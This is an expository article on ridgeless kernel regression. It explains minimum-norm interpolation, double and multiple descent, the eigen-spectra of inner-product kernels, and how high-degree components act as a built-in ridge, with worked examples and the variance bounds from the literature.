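# Ridgeless kernel regression and multiple descent

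## Kernel interpolation and the puzzle of fitting noise

Ridgeless kernel regression is a statistical prediction method that fits a function passing exactly through every training point. Of the many functions that do this, it chooses the one with the smallest norm. The choice of kernel determines which functions are available and how their norm is measured. If the training labels contain errors, the fitted function reproduces them. Statisticians long considered this a mistake and added a penalty, the "ridge", to prevent it. Since about 2018, experiments and then theorems have shown that the version without a penalty often predicts well, and that its error can fall and rise several times as the amount of training data grows.

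### Kernels and the smallest norm

The setting is regression with n training pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) whose labels are noisy. Each input xᵢ is a list of d numbers drawn from some distribution, and each label is yᵢ = f\*(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where f\* is the true function, or target, and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The aim is to predict f\*(x) at new inputs from the same distribution.

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. Common choices are the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2b²) and the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/b), where the bandwidth b sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Much of the theory concerns inner-product kernels, k(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩/d) for some function h. Let K be the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs. For the kernels considered here, K is positive definite, and therefore invertible, whenever the inputs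 are distinct.

Every kernel comes with a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The space contains all weighted sums f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(zᵢ, x), for any choice of centres zᵢ, together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is ‖f‖² = Σ αᵢαⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). The matching inner product has the "reproducing" property ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ = f(x): evaluating a function at x is the same as taking its inner product with the kernel centred there. One consequence, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is

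|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

So a function of small norm cannot change much between two very similar inputs. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes the smallest-norm fit as the smoothest in this sense, and as a pure form of Occam's razor.

Kernel ridge regression minimises Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖² over the whole space. (Papers that divide the loss by n write nλ for the same penalty.) The solution is k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y, where k(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and the training inputs. Letting λ go to zero gives the ridgeless solution, or interpolant:

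f̂(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y.

The function f̂ passes through the data because at x = xᵢ the row k(x, X) is row i of K, and multiplying that row by K⁻¹y gives yᵢ. It also has the smallest norm of any function in the space that does so. Any other such function equals f̂ + g, where g is zero at every training input. By the reproducing property, g is orthogonal to every k(xᵢ, ·), and therefore to f̂. This gives ‖f̂ + g‖² = ‖f̂‖² + ‖g‖², so adding g can only increase the norm. Belkin points out that gradient descent on the training error, started from zero, converges to this same function without a separate minimum-norm constraint.

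Two data points are enough to show the effect of the condition. Suppose k(x, x) = 1 and the two inputs have similarity c. The interpolant's squared norm is then (y₁² + y₂² − 2c·y₁y₂)/(1 − c²). With c = 0.9 and both labels equal to 1, the weights K⁻¹y are about 0.53 each and the squared norm is 1.05. If the labels are instead 1 and −1, the weights are 10 and −10 and the squared norm is 20. Both fits are exact, but noise makes the labels of close neighbours disagree, and fitting that disagreement takes large opposing weights whose contributions nearly cancel.

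A three-point example shows how a wrong label affects the interpolant. The inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the kernel is the Laplace kernel with b = 1, and the true function is zero everywhere. The labels are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle one is wrong. The weights are about −0.43, 1.31 and −0.43. The interpolant rises from 0 at the left point to 0.44 halfway to the middle point, reaches 1 at the middle point, and falls back to 0 at the right point. It is exactly zero outside this interval, so the wrong label causes error only between its two neighbours.

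In one dimension, the gaps between data points make up the whole line. If every label carries noise and the points lie close together, the Laplace interpolant is almost a chain of straight segments. At a fraction t of the way along a segment, the noise has variance ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages to 2σ²/3 however many points there are. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2020), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, cite an earlier proof by Rakhlin and Zhai that the Laplace interpolant's error does not vanish in any fixed dimension, even with a bandwidth tuned to the data. So if interpolation with this kernel is to be harmless, high dimension must be part of the reason.

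### Bias and variance

The excess error is the mean squared distance between prediction and truth, E[(f̂(x) − f\*(x))²], averaged over new inputs x. Predicting a new noisy label costs a further σ², which no method can avoid. Because f̂ is linear in the labels, substituting y = f\*(X) + ε splits it into a fit to the clean labels and a fit to the noise. Averaged over the noise, the excess error is the sum of two terms:

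bias = E[(k(x, X)K⁻¹f\*(X) − f\*(x))²]

variance = σ² · E‖k(x, X)K⁻¹‖²

In the convention of Liang and colleagues, the bias is the part of the signal that the method would miss even with noiseless labels. The variance is the error added by fitting the noise, and it does not depend on the target. Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, instead treats the part of the target that is too complex to learn as extra noise, so the variance in that paper can be large even when σ is zero.

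### Why exact fitting looked like a mistake

In the standard account, increasing λ lowers the variance and raises the bias, and the statistician chooses λ to best balance the two. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty and gives up this control. Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, summarise the conventional wisdom that a very large or infinite-dimensional function space requires a penalty, since otherwise the method can fit anything. Belkin quotes a popular textbook that says any model with no training error is "overfit to the training data" and will typically predict poorly.

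The textbook advice rested on theorems that bound the gap between test error and training error by a quantity of order √(capacity/n), where capacity measures how rich the class of functions is. Such a bound is useful when the capacity is small relative to n. It is very unlikely to be useful for an interpolant fitted to noisy labels, as Belkin shows with a two-class problem in which a fraction q of the labels are coin flips. The interpolant has zero training error, but its test error, measured against equally noisy labels, is at least q/2. Random guessing has an error of 1/2, so any valid and informative bound must lie between q/2 and 1/2. At q = 0.8 that range is 0.4 to 0.5, and no known general bound is close to that tight.

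None of this proved that interpolation fails. The theorems were silent about it, and people took the silence as a warning.

### The experiments of 2018

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, tested the warning directly and raised the puzzle that later theorists tried to solve. They fitted Gaussian and Laplace interpolants to six real datasets of images (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN), speech (TIMIT and HINT-S) and text (20 Newsgroups). For comparison, they trained the same kernels iteratively and recorded the test error during training, since stopping early acts much like a ridge. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Gaussian interpolant misclassified 1.24% of test images, compared with 1.21% at the best stopping point.

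They describe interpolation as optimal or close to optimal throughout. Their results for the Laplace kernel support this, in both squared error and classification. The results for the Gaussian kernel are more mixed. On 20 Newsgroups, its interpolant had a test squared error of 0.96, while iterative training reached as low as 0.69.

Clean labels are a weak test, though, because they contain little noise to fit. So Belkin and colleagues replaced a fraction of the labels in both the training and test sets with random ones. With ten classes and 10% random labels, even a perfect classifier is wrong 9% of the time, because one random label in ten happens to be right. The table gives their MNIST errors for 15,000 training images, with one-nearest-neighbour, which copies the label of the closest training point, for comparison. The last column, calculated from their formula for label noise, gives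 the error that the classifier trained on clean labels would have on the noisy test set.

| Classifier | Clean labels | 10% random labels | Trained clean, tested noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian interpolant | 2.07% | 12.16% | 10.9% |
| Laplace interpolant | 2.39% | 11.41% | 11.2% |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 4.60% | 21.21% | 13.1% |

All three methods fit every false label. This lowered the accuracy of the Laplace interpolant by about 0.3 percentage points, the Gaussian by 1.3 and the nearest-neighbour rule by 8. The harm therefore depended heavily on which interpolating function each method produced, rather than on exact fitting itself. Even with 80% of the labels randomised, the kernel interpolants stayed well above chance on MNIST and on a synthetic dataset with a known optimum.

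The same paper ruled out modest norms as an explanation for the interpolants' success. Belkin and colleagues proved that, for the Gaussian kernel, any function that fits noisy labels with a fixed margin has norm at least A·exp(B·n^(1/d)), for positive constants A and B. Most of the available bounds grow as a power of the norm, so they become useless as n increases. In one synthetic problem, randomising 1% of the labels raised the norm more than tenfold, but the test error stayed about optimal.

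These are mostly classification results, and a classifier can be nearly perfect while its squared error is large. For example, a prediction of 0.3 where the truth is 1 still has the right sign. Liang and Rakhlin give a cleaner comparison using squared error. They ran kernel ridge regression on pairs of MNIST digits with nine values of λ from 0 to 1.28, and for virtually every pair the test error was lowest at λ = 0. But those labels were almost free of noise. Together, the two papers give good reason to doubt that interpolation is generally ruinous, but they don't establish how much fitting noise adds to squared error.

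A geometric argument in Belkin's survey suggests why high dimension might help. It divides the d-dimensional input space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training points at the corners, and interpolates linearly inside each, so a prediction is a weighted average of d + 1 labels. For a point placed uniformly at random in a simplex, the noise in that average has variance 2σ²/(d + 2). This is 2σ²/3 when d = 1, the same as on the line, and about 0.02σ² when d = 100. The interpolant still fits the noise at the corners, but most of the volume lies far from any one of them. The argument does not apply directly to kernels, because it concerns a different interpolant and because in high dimension a new input seldom falls inside any simplex unless the sample is enormous.

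### Double descent, and more than two

The best-known illustration of the phenomenon comes from *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018). They fixed a sample of n = 10,000 MNIST images and fitted models built from p random waves, adjusting only the weight on each wave. As p grew, the test error followed the textbook U, falling and then rising to a sharp peak at p = n, the interpolation threshold, where the model first has enough parameters to fit the whole sample exactly. Past that point the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U, a pattern called double descent. At the threshold there is essentially one exact fit, and fitting the noise distorts it badly. With more waves there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest norm is less distorted. As p goes to infinity the model becomes the Gaussian-kernel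 interpolant, which had a lower test error in this experiment than the model at any finite p. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that these results are consistent with the split into bias and variance, because the variance rises sharply near the threshold and then falls.

Researchers disagree about how much this picture matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that the number of parameters can be a poor measure of a non-linear model's complexity, and that suitable regularisation removes the second descent. They suggest that this is why studies of language model scaling generally do not find it. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), there are rigorous theories for linear regression, random features and kernels, but no complete theory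 for deep networks.

For a kernel the number of parameters is in any case the wrong axis. A Gaussian kernel already sits at p = ∞, so there is nothing left to add. What can vary is the sample size, and there the same mechanism leads to a more uncomfortable conclusion: extra data can make predictions worse. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works this out for the simplest case, a linear target with coefficient vector β and inputs made of d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. For n below d the smallest-norm fit interpolates, and its excess error is approximately

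(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ² · n/(d − n).

The first term is signal not yet recovered, and it shrinks steadily as n grows. The second is fitted noise, which diverges as n approaches d. With d = 1,000, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the excess error is 0.51 at n = 500, falls to a local minimum of 0.19 at n = 900, and rises to 1.0 at n = 990. Beyond n = d, the linear model can no longer fit every label, and the error keeps falling as n grows, to 0.1 at n = 1,100 and 0.01 at n = 2,000.

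A linear model's error has one such peak because the model has only d directions to fit. A non-linear kernel also includes quadratic functions, cubic functions and so on, and each degree adds many more functions than the one before. This causes multiple descent, in which the error has several peaks, near sample sizes comparable to d, d², d³ and so on. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in an upper bound on the interpolant's error. Because it could have been an artefact of the proof, they ran a simulation, and the peaks appeared at the locations given by the bound. The simulation fixed the sample size n at 5,000, varied d and plotted only the variance, so it does not directly show error against sample size. Misiakiewicz later derived the limiting error for inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere or a hypercube, and showed that a peak can occur at each of these sample sizes but need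 not. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression*, have since recovered multiple descent in n for a broad family of product kernels.

Given a kernel, a distribution of inputs in d dimensions, n training points and an estimate of the noise level σ², a practitioner would like to know the interpolant's excess error before trusting it, and whether a positive λ would do better. One can get the variance without any labels by forming K, drawing fresh inputs and averaging ‖k(x, X)K⁻¹‖². But this gives one number for one sample, and doesn't show whether the next thousand points will raise or lower the error. The bias can't be computed this way because it depends on the unknown target. Predicting the error has to start from the kernel and the input distribution, specifically from which kinds of function the kernel weights heavily and how many of each kind there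 are to learn.

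## Working out the kernel's spectrum and its built-in penalty

A kernel's spectrum is a list of functions, each paired with a number that measures how heavily the kernel weights it. The functions are eigenfunctions and the numbers are eigenvalues. Both come from the operator T that averages a function against the kernel over the input distribution:

(Tf)(z) = E[k(z, x) f(x)].

An eigenfunction eᵢ is a function that T only rescales: Teᵢ = λᵢeᵢ. Different eigenfunctions are uncorrelated over the inputs. If each is scaled to have mean square 1, the kernel is the sum k(x, x′) = Σ λᵢ eᵢ(x) eᵢ(x′), and a function f = Σ cᵢeᵢ has squared norm Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.001 therefore has squared norm 1,000, so a smallest-norm fit will contain little of it unless fitting the data requires more.

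The spectrum depends on both the kernel and the input distribution. For the linear kernel ⟨x, x′⟩/d and inputs with independent, mean-zero coordinates, the eigenfunctions are the coordinates, and a coordinate with variance v has eigenvalue v/d. Changing the variances therefore changes the spectrum without changing the kernel's formula.

### Counting functions by degree

The spectrum of an inner-product kernel is easiest to calculate when the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d. The kernel is h(t) with t = ⟨x, x′⟩/d, which on this sphere is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. Rotating both inputs together leaves t unchanged. As a result, every degree-k component (a polynomial of degree k orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree) is an eigenfunction, and all components of the same degree share one eigenvalue.

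Misiakiewicz gives the exact number of independent functions of degree k:

N(d,k) = (2k + d − 2)/(d − 2) · C(k + d − 3, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For d = 30 this gives 30 functions of degree 1, 464 of degree 2 and 4,930 of degree 3. One can check the second number by hand. Thirty coordinates have 30 squares and 435 products of distinct pairs, which makes 465 quadratic terms, but on the sphere the squares add up to a constant, so one of the 465 is redundant. On the hypercube, where every coordinate is 1 or −1, each square is itself a constant and only the 435 products remain.

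For large d, N(d,k) is close to d^k/k!. At d = 30, the approximation gives 450 for degree 2 and 4,500 for degree 3, which are 3% and 9% too low.

The thresholds are running totals of these counts. Including the constant function, there are 31 independent functions of degree at most 1, 495 of degree at most 2, and 5,425 of degree at most 3. In *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2023) place the variance peaks at such totals. Their kernels have no constant term, so their totals are smaller by one. The running total and N(d,k) alone are equivalent in the limit of large d, but they found that the total is more accurate at finite d. A sample of 2,000 training points in 30 dimensions therefore lies between the second and third thresholds.

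### Finding the weights

The kernel's weight on each degree comes from rewriting h as a sum

h(t) = Σ μₖ Qₖ(t).

Here Qₖ is the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree k, scaled so that Qₖ(1) = 1. It equals the average of Y(x)Y(x′) over the N(d,k) orthonormal functions Y of degree k. The weight μₖ is therefore spread evenly over these functions, and each has eigenvalue μₖ/N(d,k). If the weights are of order 1, the eigenvalues are of order d^(−k). Setting t = 1 shows that the weights add up to h(1).

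To find them, one can expand h in powers of t and convert each power. The first two polynomials are Q₀ = 1 and Q₁ = t, and the square converts as t² = 1/d + (1 − 1/d)Q₂. Almost all of the t² term thus goes to degree 2, and a fraction 1/d leaks into the constant. As d grows the leaks vanish and μₖ tends to the Taylor coefficient h⁽ᵏ⁾(0)/k!. (Misiakiewicz's paper prints this limit without the factorial. That can't be right under the paper's own scaling: for h(t) = e^t every derivative at zero is 1, and the weights would add up to infinity instead of e.)

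The function e^t is a useful example because on the sphere it equals the Gaussian kernel up to a constant factor. Since ‖x − x′‖² = 2d − 2⟨x, x′⟩, the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth √d is e^t divided by e. Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not change the interpolant, so the two kernels make the same predictions. The table shows the spectrum at d = 30, calculated from the exact expansion. Its last column gives the total weight on all higher degrees.

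| Degree k | N(30,k) | Running total | Weight μₖ | Limit 1/k! | Eigenvalue | Weight above k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.017 | 1 | 1.017 | 1.701 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 1.016 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.686 |
| 2 | 464 | 495 | 0.490 | 0.5 | 0.0011 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 4,930 | 5,425 | 0.153 | 0.167 | 0.00003 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 40,455 | 45,880 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.0000009 | 0.007 |

From degree 0 to degree 4, the weights fall by a factor of only about 30, while the eigenvalues fall by a factor of more than a million, almost entirely because each degree's weight is divided among many more functions than the last. The thresholds therefore depend much more on d than on the choice of h.

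Some kernels, however, give certain degrees no weight. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, point out that the function max(u, 0), a common building block of neural networks, is the sum of a linear function and an even one. A kernel made from random features of this kind has zero weight on degrees 3, 5, 7 and so on, so its interpolant cannot represent those parts of a target, however large the sample. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided the problem by shifting the function sideways, and almost any shift works.

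### Three parts of the kernel matrix

The spectrum describes the kernel over the whole distribution, but the interpolant depends on the n × n matrix K. If d stays fixed while n grows, the largest eigenvalues of K/n converge to those of T. In high dimension, this holds only for the eigenvalues for the low degrees.

The kernel matrix is also a sum over degrees, K = Σ μₖ𝐐ₖ, where 𝐐ₖ is the n × n matrix with entries Qₖ(⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/d). Xiao and colleagues explain the behaviour of 𝐐ₖ through a table of the degree-k functions' values on the sample, with one row per training point and one column per function.

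For low degrees, the table has many more points than functions. With so many points to average over, functions that are uncorrelated over the distribution are nearly uncorrelated on the sample too. The matrix μₖ𝐐ₖ then has N(d,k) eigenvalues close to nμₖ/N(d,k), and the rest are zero. With n = 2,000, d = 30 and h(t) = e^t, there is one eigenvalue near 2,000 for the constant, 30 near 68 for the linear functions, and 464 scattered around 2.1 for the quadratic ones.

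For high degrees the table is wide, with many more functions than points. Now the rows are nearly orthogonal, so 𝐐ₖ is close to the identity matrix. Its diagonal entries are exactly 1, because Qₖ(1) = 1. High-degree functions vary so rapidly that their values at two different training points are almost unrelated, agreeing for some of the N(d,k) functions and disagreeing for others. An off-diagonal entry therefore has mean zero and variance 1/N(d,k).

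In between, when n is comparable to N(d,k), the table is roughly square and neither simplification holds. The eigenvalues of 𝐐ₖ then spread over a wide range, described by a law from random matrix theory. So near the threshold for degree ℓ the matrix has three parts:

K ≈ (degrees below ℓ: few, large eigenvalues) + μ_ℓ𝐐_ℓ + μ_{>ℓ}I,

where μ_{>ℓ} is the total weight on degrees above ℓ. Well between two thresholds the middle part joins one of its neighbours. If n ≍ d^γ with γ not an integer, and ℓ is the integer part of γ, then K is approximately K_{≤ℓ} + μ_{>ℓ}I. Here K_{≤ℓ} is the kernel matrix with all degrees above ℓ removed.

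Ghorbani and colleagues proved that, for inputs on the sphere, the error from replacing the high degrees by a multiple of the identity tends to zero for all high degrees at once. The average squared distance of the eigenvalues of 𝐐ₖ from 1 shows how fast. It equals the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries divided by n, or about n/N(d,k). For n = 2,000 and d = 30, this is 0.05 at degree 4 but 0.41 at degree 3, where the eigenvalues typically differ from 1 by 0.64. The degree-3 matrix is therefore far from the identity, and it has most of the weight above degree 2.

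Increasing the dimension helps only slowly. At n = d^2.5, midway between the second and third thresholds on a logarithmic scale, the ratio n/N(d,3) is about 6/√d, which falls to 0.01 only when d reaches 360,000. For realistic dimensions, it is therefore safer to keep the next degree as a separate middle part and replace only the degrees above it. Xiao and colleagues keep a middle part in their formulas, and they found that the formulas agreed well with simulations of modest size.

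### Why the high degrees act as a ridge

Kernel ridge regression replaces K with K + λI. The approximation K ≈ K_{≤ℓ} + μ_{>ℓ}I has the same form, with μ_{>ℓ} in place of λ. This alone does not make the interpolant a ridge regression, because the prediction also depends on the similarities k(x, X) between the new input and the training points.

Write α = K⁻¹y for the interpolant's weights on the training points. At a new input x, the degree-k part of the prediction is μₖ Σ αᵢQₖ(⟨x, xᵢ⟩/d). Averaged over x, its square is about μₖ²‖α‖²/N(d,k). No eigenvalue of K is much below μ_{>ℓ}, so ‖α‖² is at most of order n, and for degrees above ℓ the whole expression is of order n/N(d,k), which tends to zero. The high degrees therefore contribute almost nothing to the prediction at a typical new input, and

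f̂(x) ≈ k_{≤ℓ}(x, X)(K_{≤ℓ} + μ_{>ℓ}I)⁻¹y.

This is exactly ridge regression with a kernel that contains only degrees up to ℓ and a penalty of μ_{>ℓ}, the built-in ridge. For e^t, the built-in ridge above degree 2 is 0.195 at d = 30 and tends to e − 1 − 1 − ½ ≈ 0.218 as d grows. An explicit penalty λ adds to it, giving a total penalty of λ + μ_{>ℓ}.

Unlike a ridge fit, the interpolant passes through the training data. When the new input equals xᵢ, every Qₖ equals 1, and the high degrees together contribute μ_{>ℓ}αᵢ, which is exactly the gap between the label yᵢ and the low-degree ridge fit. So the interpolant is a smooth low-degree function plus a narrow spike at each training point. The spikes account for the residuals of the smooth part, including noise, and a new input almost never lands on one.

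The low-dimensional Laplace example in the first section had no such separation, because the effect of a wrong label reached its neighbours.

The size of the built-in ridge is meaningful only relative to the weight on the degree being learned, since multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies both. This relative ridge is ζₖ = (λ + μ_{>k})/μₖ, and the bandwidth controls it. On the sphere, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth b is proportional to exp(st) with s = d/b², and its weights tend to s^k/k!. With λ = 0, the relative ridge at degree 2 is then about 0.19 for s = ½, 0.44 for s = 1 and 1.19 for s = 2. A narrower kernel puts more of its weight on high degrees and so regularises the low ones more strongly. For this reason, Liang and Rakhlin expect the familiar trade-off between bias and variance to reappear as the bandwidth varies, even though every fit is exact.

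A similar effect occurs in ordinary linear regression. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) analyses a model in which many observed features reflect a smaller number of hidden variables. When the features greatly outnumber the training points and the signal is strong, the best penalty is λ → 0, because the effective penalty stays positive in that limit. In kernel regression, the eigenfunctions that are too numerous to learn likewise keep the effective penalty positive.

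### Where the idea came from: samples comparable to the dimension

The first result of this kind concerned n ≍ d, and its purpose had nothing to do with interpolation. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, wanted to know how kernel versions of principal component analysis behave on high-dimensional data. He considered inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix C, generated by mixing d independent variables, and let τ be the average variance per coordinate. For a smooth function h he proved that the kernel matrix approaches

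a·𝟏𝟏ᵀ + h′(0)·XXᵀ/d + υI, with υ = h(τ) − h(0) − h′(0)τ.

The first term is a constant matrix with a = h(0) + h″(0)·tr(C²)/(2d²). The second is the kernel matrix of a linear kernel, and the third is a multiple of the identity. The approximation holds in operator norm, meaning that the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference tends to zero. Each eigenvalue of the kernel matrix therefore gets close to the corresponding eigenvalue of the simpler matrix.

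The proof expands h entry by entry. Off the diagonal, ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/d is of order 1/√d, so a Taylor series around zero is accurate. On the diagonal, ‖xᵢ‖²/d is close to τ, so the entry is close to h(τ). The constant and linear terms account for only h(0) + h′(0)τ of this, and υ is the remainder. The quadratic term needs the most care because, although each of its off-diagonal entries is only of order 1/d, there are about n² of them and together they do not vanish. El Karoui showed that they can be replaced by their average, which gives the small correction to a. The cubic term is negligible.

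For e^t and τ = 1, υ is e − 2 ≈ 0.718. This is the total weight above degree 1 in the large-d limit, so the two derivations agree. El Karoui's version doesn't need the data to lie on a sphere and allows the variance to differ between directions, but it covers only the first threshold.

El Karoui concluded that the problem is "essentially linear" in this regime, and that intuitions from low dimension about what non-linear kernels can do are badly wrong. He also cautioned that the inputs in his model lie close to a sphere and are nearly orthogonal, which may not be true of real datasets.

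Liang and Rakhlin put the same theorem to the opposite use. Others had taken it to mean that kernels are no help in high dimension, and they saw that the term υI could explain why interpolation does so little harm. Assuming that n is comparable to d, that f\* belongs to the kernel's space and that the largest eigenvalue of C is at most 1, they proved an upper bound on the interpolant's excess error. For centred data, and apart from terms that vanish as n and d grow, it is the sum of

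variance bound: (8σ²‖C‖/d) · Σⱼ sⱼ/(r + sⱼ)²

bias bound: ‖f\*‖² · min over m of { (1/n) Σ_{j>m} λⱼ(K) + 2M√(m/n) }.

Here ‖C‖ is the largest eigenvalue of C, the sⱼ are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d, the λⱼ(K) are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K in decreasing order, and M is an upper limit on k(x, x). The ratio r = υ/h′(0) is the built-in ridge relative to the kernel's linear part. Everything except σ² and ‖f\*‖ can be computed from the training inputs, so a practitioner who guesses those two could calculate the bound before trusting the fit.

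The kernel's curvature affects the variance bound through r. The quantity υ is the height of h above its tangent line at zero, measured at τ. For a linear kernel this height is zero, and a single small sⱼ adds 1/sⱼ to the bound, which can be very large. When r > 0, each term is at most 1/(4r).

However, curvature also keeps the bias bound from falling much below υ‖f\*‖², because every eigenvalue of K is at least about υ. The total is small only when υ is small but not too small, which depends on the geometry of the data. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, τ is small and so is υ. Liang and Rakhlin calculated both bounds, dropping constant factors, for d = 100, n = 500 and the kernel exp(2t), with covariance eigenvalues decaying at three different rates.

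| Decay of covariance eigenvalues | r | Variance bound (× σ²) | Bias bound (× ‖f\*‖²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.005 | 14.3 | 0.08 |
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Slow | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.62 |

This is the usual trade-off, except that the data determine the penalty instead of the statistician. In Liang and Rakhlin's simulations, the actual error was also lowest at an intermediate rate of decay. Both bounds can vanish in favourable cases. For example, if only a small fraction ε of the directions carry any variance, the variance bound is of order εd/n and the bias bound is of order ε. But the built-in ridge does not guarantee a good fit. Liang and Rakhlin note that interpolation does poorly on Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, and that the variance itself is large in this case, not just its bound.

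### The MNIST digit pairs

The experiment that motivated this work used all 45 pairs of MNIST digits. For each pair, Liang and Rakhlin labelled one digit 1 and the other −1 and fitted a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/d), to about 10,000 images with d = 784 pixels. They measured squared error on the test images as a percentage of the variance of the labels. A positive λ gave a lower error than interpolation (λ = 0) for only one pair on the grid of nine values of λ, and for none when the choice was between 0, 0.1 and 1.

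Liang and Rakhlin report that error rose substantially with λ. For the digits 0 and 1, it was 0.54% at λ = 0, 1.01% at λ = 0.1 and 1.71% at λ = 1. For 4 and 9, which look more alike, it was 10.2%, 11.6% and 18.1%. The eigenvalues of both the kernel matrix and the pixel covariance decayed quickly, which is the kind of geometry for which their bound is favourable.

Even at λ = 0, the kernel matrix contains a built-in ridge penalty, so the experiment compares a smaller total penalty with larger ones. The smallest available penalty performed best, as expected, because these labels are nearly noiseless and a larger penalty removes little variance and mostly adds bias.

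## Estimating the cost of fitted noise as the sample grows

When the labels are noisy, the variance can matter more than the bias. The first section gave the interpolant's variance as σ² · E‖K⁻¹k(X, x)‖², with k(X, x) here written as a column. If the noise level differs between inputs, this is an upper bound, with σ² as the largest noise variance. The vector K⁻¹k(X, x) contains the weight of each training label in the prediction at x, and its squared length is the factor that multiplies the noise variance in the prediction. Copying a single label gives a factor of 1, and averaging 100 labels equally gives 0.01.

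Liang and colleagues worked out how this factor depends on n and d. For an inner-product kernel and a sample size between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), they proved that

variance ≤ C·σ²·(d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1)),

where C depends on ℓ, the kernel and the input distribution, but not on n or d. As the sample grows, d^ℓ/n falls and n/d^(ℓ+1) rises.

### Where the two terms come from

We can use the built-in ridge to quickly derive the approximate error from fitted noise. When the sample size is well between two thresholds, noise affects both the smooth part of the interpolant, which has degree at most ℓ, and the spikes at the training points.

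The smooth part has one coefficient for each of the p functions of degree at most ℓ. Each coefficient is in effect an average over n noisy labels, with a variance of about σ²/n, so together they add about σ²p/n to the error, the same as in ordinary least squares with p coefficients. Since p is close to d^ℓ/ℓ!, this is the d^ℓ/n term.

The spikes account for the noise that the smooth part leaves over, which is nearly all of it when p is much smaller than n. The interpolant's weights on the training points are then about εᵢ/μ_{>ℓ}, and their squares add up to about nσ²/μ_{>ℓ}². Putting this into the previous section's formula for the size of the degree-k part of a prediction shows that degree ℓ + 1 costs about

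σ² · (μ_{ℓ+1}/μ_{>ℓ})² · n/N(d,ℓ+1).

Each further degree adds less error from fitted noise, by a factor of order d. Together these contributions give the n/d^(ℓ+1) term, which grows with n because every new training point adds another spike.

For the kernel e^t with d = 30 and n = 2,000, the previous section's table gives p = 495, μ₃ = 0.153, μ_{>2} = 0.195 and N(30,3) = 4,930. With these values, the smooth part and the spikes each add about 0.25σ² to the excess error, so fitted noise adds roughly 0.5σ² in total. This estimate is rough because the degree-3 part of K is far from a multiple of the identity at this sample size.

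A polynomial kernel of degree ℓ produces no spikes. For such kernels, Liang and colleagues proved a variance bound of Cσ²d^ℓ/n for every n above about d^ℓ log d. The kernel is built from only p functions, so once n exceeds p it cannot fit every label, and the method becomes ordinary least squares. The spike term is absent because it comes from continuing to interpolate as n grows. The linear model in the first section is the case ℓ = 1, which is why its error keeps falling once n is past d.

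### Conditions on the data, kernel and target

The theorem covers inputs whose d coordinates are drawn independently from one distribution. That distribution must have mean zero, be sub-Gaussian (its tails shrink at least as fast as a Gaussian's), and not be confined to a finite set of values. The last condition rules out the hypercube, where the squares of the coordinates are constant. Liang and colleagues expect similar results for rotated versions of the inputs the theorem covers, but they note that d measures the difficulty of the problem only if there is some independence between coordinates.

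The kernel is h(⟨x, x′⟩/d), where h has a Taylor series that converges everywhere and has no negative coefficients. The coefficients of t, t², …, t^ℓ must be positive, and so must at least one coefficient of degree 2ℓ + 3 or higher. The function e^t satisfies these conditions for every ℓ. The sample size n must lie between d^ℓ log d and d^(ℓ+1), up to constant factors. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−c·n/d^ℓ) over the draw of the training inputs, for some constant c > 0.

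To bound the whole excess error, Liang and colleagues also assume that the target has the form f\*(x) = E[k(x, z)ρ(z)], where z has the same distribution as the inputs and the function ρ has a bounded fourth moment. The target is then a weighted average of kernel functions. If k(x, x) is bounded as well, the bias is at most a constant multiple of d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1), so the bound on the total error has the same form as the bound on the variance. Gaussian inputs satisfy the requirements for the variance bound, but with h(t) = e^t, k(x, x) = exp(‖x‖²/d) is unbounded, so the bias theorem does not cover them.

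### Proving the bound

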